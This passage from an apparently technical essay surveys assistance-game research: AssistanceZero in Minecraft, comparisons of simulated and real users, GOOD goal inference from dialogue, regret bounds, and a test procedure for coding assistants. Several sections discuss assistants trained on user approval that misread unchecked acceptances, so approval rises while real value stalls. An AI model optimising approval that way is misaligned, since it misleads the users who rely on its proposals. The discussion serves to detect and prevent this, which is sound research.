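- an estimate of the total reward still to come

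The assistant uses these outputs in a Monte Carlo tree search. In each simulation, it tries an action, draws a user response from the predicted probabilities and works out the new state. It scores each step by averaging the reward over the predicted goals. When it reaches a history it has not explored, it stops and uses the reward estimate. After many simulations, it favours the action it tried most often. During training, the assistant plays games with a simulated user, then adjusts the network so that its outputs match the search results and what happened in the games.

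With the same simulated user, this assistant built 27% of the house and cut the user's block actions from 200 to 158. Switching off the search after training made no difference, so the network had learned what the search found. Removing the network's memory of earlier steps reduced the assistant's contribution to about zero, because those steps are its only evidence about the goal.

The first output stands in for the belief b(θ). The reward is a sum over blocks, so separate probabilities for each location are enough to calculate an action's expected reward. But in code, whether a change to one file is good often depends on changes to other files, so a coding assistant would need a belief about combinations of changes.

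### Which simulated user to train with

To build simulated users, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions, half of them with a human assistant. They compared eight models. Two were trained only to earn reward, and one of these, which used PPO, approximates a Boltzmann-rational user. Three imitated the recorded actions, using different sets of sessions. The other three used a method called piKL, which searches for rewarding actions but starts from the imitation model's probabilities, so it tends to avoid actions that people rarely take. The table shows four of the eight:

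| Model of the user | Prediction error (lower is better) | House built after 5 minutes | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only, PPO | 12.23 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Reward only, AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation, all sessions | 1.89 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| piKL, all sessions | 1.98 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

The Boltzmann-like model predicted people worst. The imitation model predicted single actions best, but its simulated user built too slowly, apparently because small errors accumulate. Each error takes the simulated user further from anything the recorded people did, which makes the next error more likely. Planning corrected the slow building with little loss of accuracy, but the designer has to decide how closely the planner should follow the imitation model. The simulated user had built 60% of the house after five minutes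 with a looser setting and 36% with a tighter one. Laidlaw and colleagues chose a setting in between, which came closest to the 42% that people had built.

Both methods can also mispredict how users judge bad proposals. If the recordings contain few bad proposals, an imitation model learns that people accept nearly everything, but not how they respond to a bad one. Adding a planner could make the predictions worse, because the planner has access to θ and searches for high reward, so it would reject bad proposals that real users accept.

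### What the Minecraft study tested

The chosen piKL user needed 245 block actions when working alone. AssistanceZero reduced this to 179 and built 26% of the house, while an assistant trained to imitate a human helper reduced it only to 241 and built 3%.

Sixteen people then each built one house five times, first for practice, then alone and with each of three assistants in varying order. On a five-point helpfulness scale, they gave AssistanceZero 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and an expert human 4.0. They needed significantly fewer block actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two wrong blocks, it would break the other wrong ones.

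Those corrections were easy to make because participants could display the goal as a transparent blueprint over the world, compare each block with it and remove a wrong block in one action. The assistant built without waiting for approval, so a block that a user left alone was probably right. Nobody had to judge a change that was too large to read or had hidden effects. The study is good evidence that an assistant can learn one of an enormous number of goals from reliable corrections, but it does not test what happens when users miss mistakes. Hiding part of the blueprint until the house was finished would be a simple way to test this.

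### Prompting a language model to play the user

For chat assistants, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest prompting one language model to act as a user with a given task and having another score the result. A coding version could hide some of the tests from the simulated user, so the assistant would gain by finding bugs the user had not noticed. This approach needs no recordings and works for almost any task. When it fails, it is usually because the simulated user is too cooperative and knowledgeable.

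Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, asked 451 people to play customers in 165 customer-service tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. The simulated users tended to give all the details at once and to politely try another approach where people complained. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that switching the language model that played the user could change an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points.

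*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) reports the more worrying result for an assistant that learns from approval. It compares real and simulated replies in the same chatbot conversations. When the assistant had endorsed a user's claim, the main simulated user objected to 58% of the endorsements that a judge model labelled wrong and 16% of those it labelled right. Real users who replied objected to 12% and 7%. A lack of objection from the simulated user therefore halves the odds that the assistant was wrong, while a lack of objection from a real user lowers them by only about 5%. An assistant trained with this simulated user would give far too much weight to a real user's lack of objection.

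The figures are exploratory, and the judge came from the same family of models as the simulated user, so their judgments of what is wrong may be similar. Telling the simulated user to rely only on knowledge the real user had shown reduced the problem but did not remove it.

Fitting the simulated user to real users' messages can help in training an assistant. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one assistant with different simulated users and had 283 people compare the results. The copy trained with a role-playing language model won 51% of comparisons against the original assistant, which is no detectable improvement. The copy trained with a model fitted to real users' messages won 58%. On a separate benchmark, the advantage was not significant for maths or coding.

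A user model fitted to data is not always more realistic than a prompted one. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) introduced a user model trained on real conversations, and current assistants performed worse with it than with prompted users. When Zhou and colleagues gave that model their customer-service roles, it scored 62 out of 100 for similarity to people, while the best prompted model scored 76. They attribute the lower score to its difficulty following complex instructions. Another option is to add profiles of individual users, which raised the correlation between simulated and human judgments from 0.61 to 0.77 in *SimulatorArena* (2025).

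None of these methods ensures that a simulated user checks proposals as rarely as real users do. It may be better for the designer to draw at random whether the user checks, using a measured rate, than to leave that decision to the language model. The model would then see the changed files only when the user checks. The designer should also limit what else the simulated user can inspect. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users of coding agents, describes an earlier simulator that could inspect the program with its own tools, which is closer than many real users would ever look.

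### Goals written as sentences

Minecraft has many possible goals, but they all have the same form. In conversation, a user may start with "buy cake ingredients", then ask for a vanilla cake for 12, and later add that it must contain no dairy. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) defines an open-universe assistance game for such cases. The user has a set of goals that can grow, shrink and change, rather than one fixed θ, and the reward is the number of current goals the assistant has satisfied.

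Exact inference is impossible here, so the GOOD method uses language models to approximate it. After each exchange, a language model proposes new sets of goals in response to one prompt and removes unlikely sets in response to another. In one version, a model then compares the remaining sets in pairs, picking the one more likely given the conversation, and GOOD ranks the sets by their share of wins. The assistant acts on the sets with a high and stable share, and can ask about the others.

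However, a share of wins is not a probability. If 20 candidates are all compared with each other and there are no ties, their shares add up to 10 instead of 1. An assistant would have to convert these scores into calibrated probabilities before weighing a proposal's possible benefit against its possible harm.

In a test with 30 multiple-choice questions, the method ranked candidate goals well but had difficulty generating the right one. When the candidates included the right answer, pairwise comparison always chose it, while direct prompting chose it 56% to 63% of the time. When the model had to generate the candidates itself, pairwise comparison was right only 33% of the time, about the same as the alternatives.

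Ma and colleagues tested GOOD on grocery shopping, household robotics and coding. At least one version of GOOD matched or beat assistants that kept only the conversation or a summary of it, though it used somewhat more computing power. Language models simulated the users and scored the results. In a small check, human raters ranked the methods similarly, but they judged finished work against a written profile rather than using the assistant for their own goals. GOOD also scored much higher on interpretability, which is unsurprising because the scoring penalised any system that did not display its goals.

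The readable list may still be the most useful part for people who can't check proposals. A user who can't read forty files can read an entry such as "wants the billing job left alone" and correct it if it's wrong. Ma and colleagues leave studying such corrections to future work.

### Learning with a guarantee

All these methods depend on a user model that may be wrong. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove results for an assistant that has no user model at all. In each of T rounds, the user sees a goal θ_t and acts, the assistant responds to that action, and both receive the reward. The goal can change between rounds, but not in reaction to what the assistant did. Assistance regret compares the rewards the pair earned, r_t, with those of the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight:

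α · max over (π_U, π_A) of Σ_t r(π_U, π_A; θ_t) − Σ_t r_t

Their algorithms ensure that regret per round shrinks towards zero for α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. If the best pair would average 0.9 per round, the learners' average will approach at least 0.57. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share in every game, unless two classes of computational problem that most experts believe are different are in fact the same.

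The factor comes from diminishing returns. An assistant's policy is a list with one response for each action the user can take, and the user picks the action whose response best suits their goal. Each added response helps less because earlier ones already serve some of the goals. In the simplest problems of this kind, choosing k items one at a time closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap at each step, so the gap left at the end is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original, which is less than 1/e.

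The assistant only has to run a separate learning algorithm for each possible user action and keep track of which responses earned the most reward. The user has to do much more, none of which an ordinary user would do. In each round, the user's algorithm takes all the past goals, computes a good pair of policies for both players and plays the user's half. It also has to change policy rarely enough for the assistant to keep up. Halving the regret per round then takes roughly 16 times as many rounds. A faster version needs only about four times as many, but the user and assistant must agree beforehand on a code in which the user spells out each new policy through a series of actions, which an ordinary user wouldn't do either.

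The theorem also requires the assistant to see the true reward after every round. In the billing example, it sees only that the user clicked "accept". The guarantee could apply to proposals only if the assistant got a reliable score from another source, such as feedback given after the consequences are known. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open the case where the assistant also has private information, as it does when it has read forty files and the user has not.

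### A test procedure

Without a guarantee that covers real users, the designer has to test the assistant. High approval is not enough, since people approve nearly all permission prompts in the field. Each of these five tests can expose a failure that the approval rate would hide:

| Test | Failure it exposes | How the failure looks in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Seed proposals of known quality | The response model assumes too much checking | Users accept good and bad seeds at similar rates, but the model predicted a wide gap |
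| Use simulated users that differ from the assistant's own user model | The assistant works only with the user it trained on | High scores with its own model and much lower ones with others |
| Give simulated users defaults of both signs | The assistant mistakes habits for preferences | Inferred goals follow the default, not the goal |
| Check the calibration of the belief | The assistant is overconfident | Goals it considers 95% likely are right much less often |
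| Judge outcomes later or ask experts | Approval no longer tracks value | Approval rises while later scores stay flat or fall |

**Seeded proposals.** If users accept about 86% of bad proposals, the designer needs to seed about 46 bad proposals to measure that rate to within 10 percentage points. At one seeded proposal per 50 prompts, this takes 2,300 prompts, so the designer will usually have to pool data across users. The test should also record the assistant's belief before and after each answer. If a user approves the deletion of a production database and the assistant concludes that the user wanted it gone, the response model is wrong, even if the seeded proposal did no damage.

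Zhu and colleagues' simulated users followed the assistant's assumed formula exactly, so those results could not reveal this failure. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues deliberately tested their assistant with a simulator that differed from its internal user model. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each of their eight user models and tested every assistant with all eight. Testing with different simulators can give early warning that an assistant will do badly with people. In Suh and colleagues' experiments, assistants trained with role-playing users did much worse with the simulator fitted to real messages, and the one tested with people showed no gain with them either.

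The simulated users have to differ in how they check proposals. Two language models that inspect every proposal will agree with each other and show nothing about what happens when users accept proposals without checking them. The designer should include some simulated users who check every proposal, some who check one in five, and some who check none. With users who never check, the assistant's belief about the goal should end up close to where it started, because their answers contain no information about the goal.

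Simulation results also need to be checked against results with real people. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks and reporting whether the agents rank in the same order.

In the earlier example of users who want either tidy code or a quick fix, suppose the assistant assumes that users have no default lean towards yes or no, but their true default log-odds of saying yes are +3. After ten answers from a user who wants a quick fix, the assistant will typically put the odds at about 10,000 to 1 that the user wants tidy code. With a true default of −3, it makes the opposite mistake about users who want tidy code. Within each group it infers the same goal for nearly everyone, so if the goals are evenly split, it is right about half the time. Users who lean towards yes end up with worse code despite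 a very high approval rate, while users who lean towards no keep the code they had.

Testing calibration requires users whose goals the designer knows, so the designer has to assign the goals, as with the Minecraft blueprint. It is best to examine acceptances and rejections separately. If users check only one refactor in five, an assistant that assumes careful checking treats acceptances as much stronger evidence than they are but interprets rejections correctly, so combining the two would make the error look smaller. An assistant that never updates its prior can also be perfectly calibrated, so the designer should report log loss as well, which shows whether the assistant learned anything.

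**Later and expert judgment.** Automatic checks and users' verdicts can differ greatly. In Zhou and colleagues' study, when an interaction failed the automatic check of the final database, users still considered it successful 71% of the time. Zhou and colleagues see this as a sign that the check is too crude, and it does reject some acceptable outcomes. But users couldn't inspect the database, so some may have approved failures they couldn't see. An expert who reads the records could tell which explanation applies in each case.

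For a coding assistant, experts should review a random sample of accepted and rejected proposals without knowing how the user answered. The sample should include rejected proposals because a good proposal that the user turned down leaves no trace in the code. The experts can tell whether a refactor breaks the billing job, but they also need to know the user's goal to judge whether the refactor was worth making. After a few weeks, the designer should go back to the users, show them what the experts found and ask whether they would still give the same answer.
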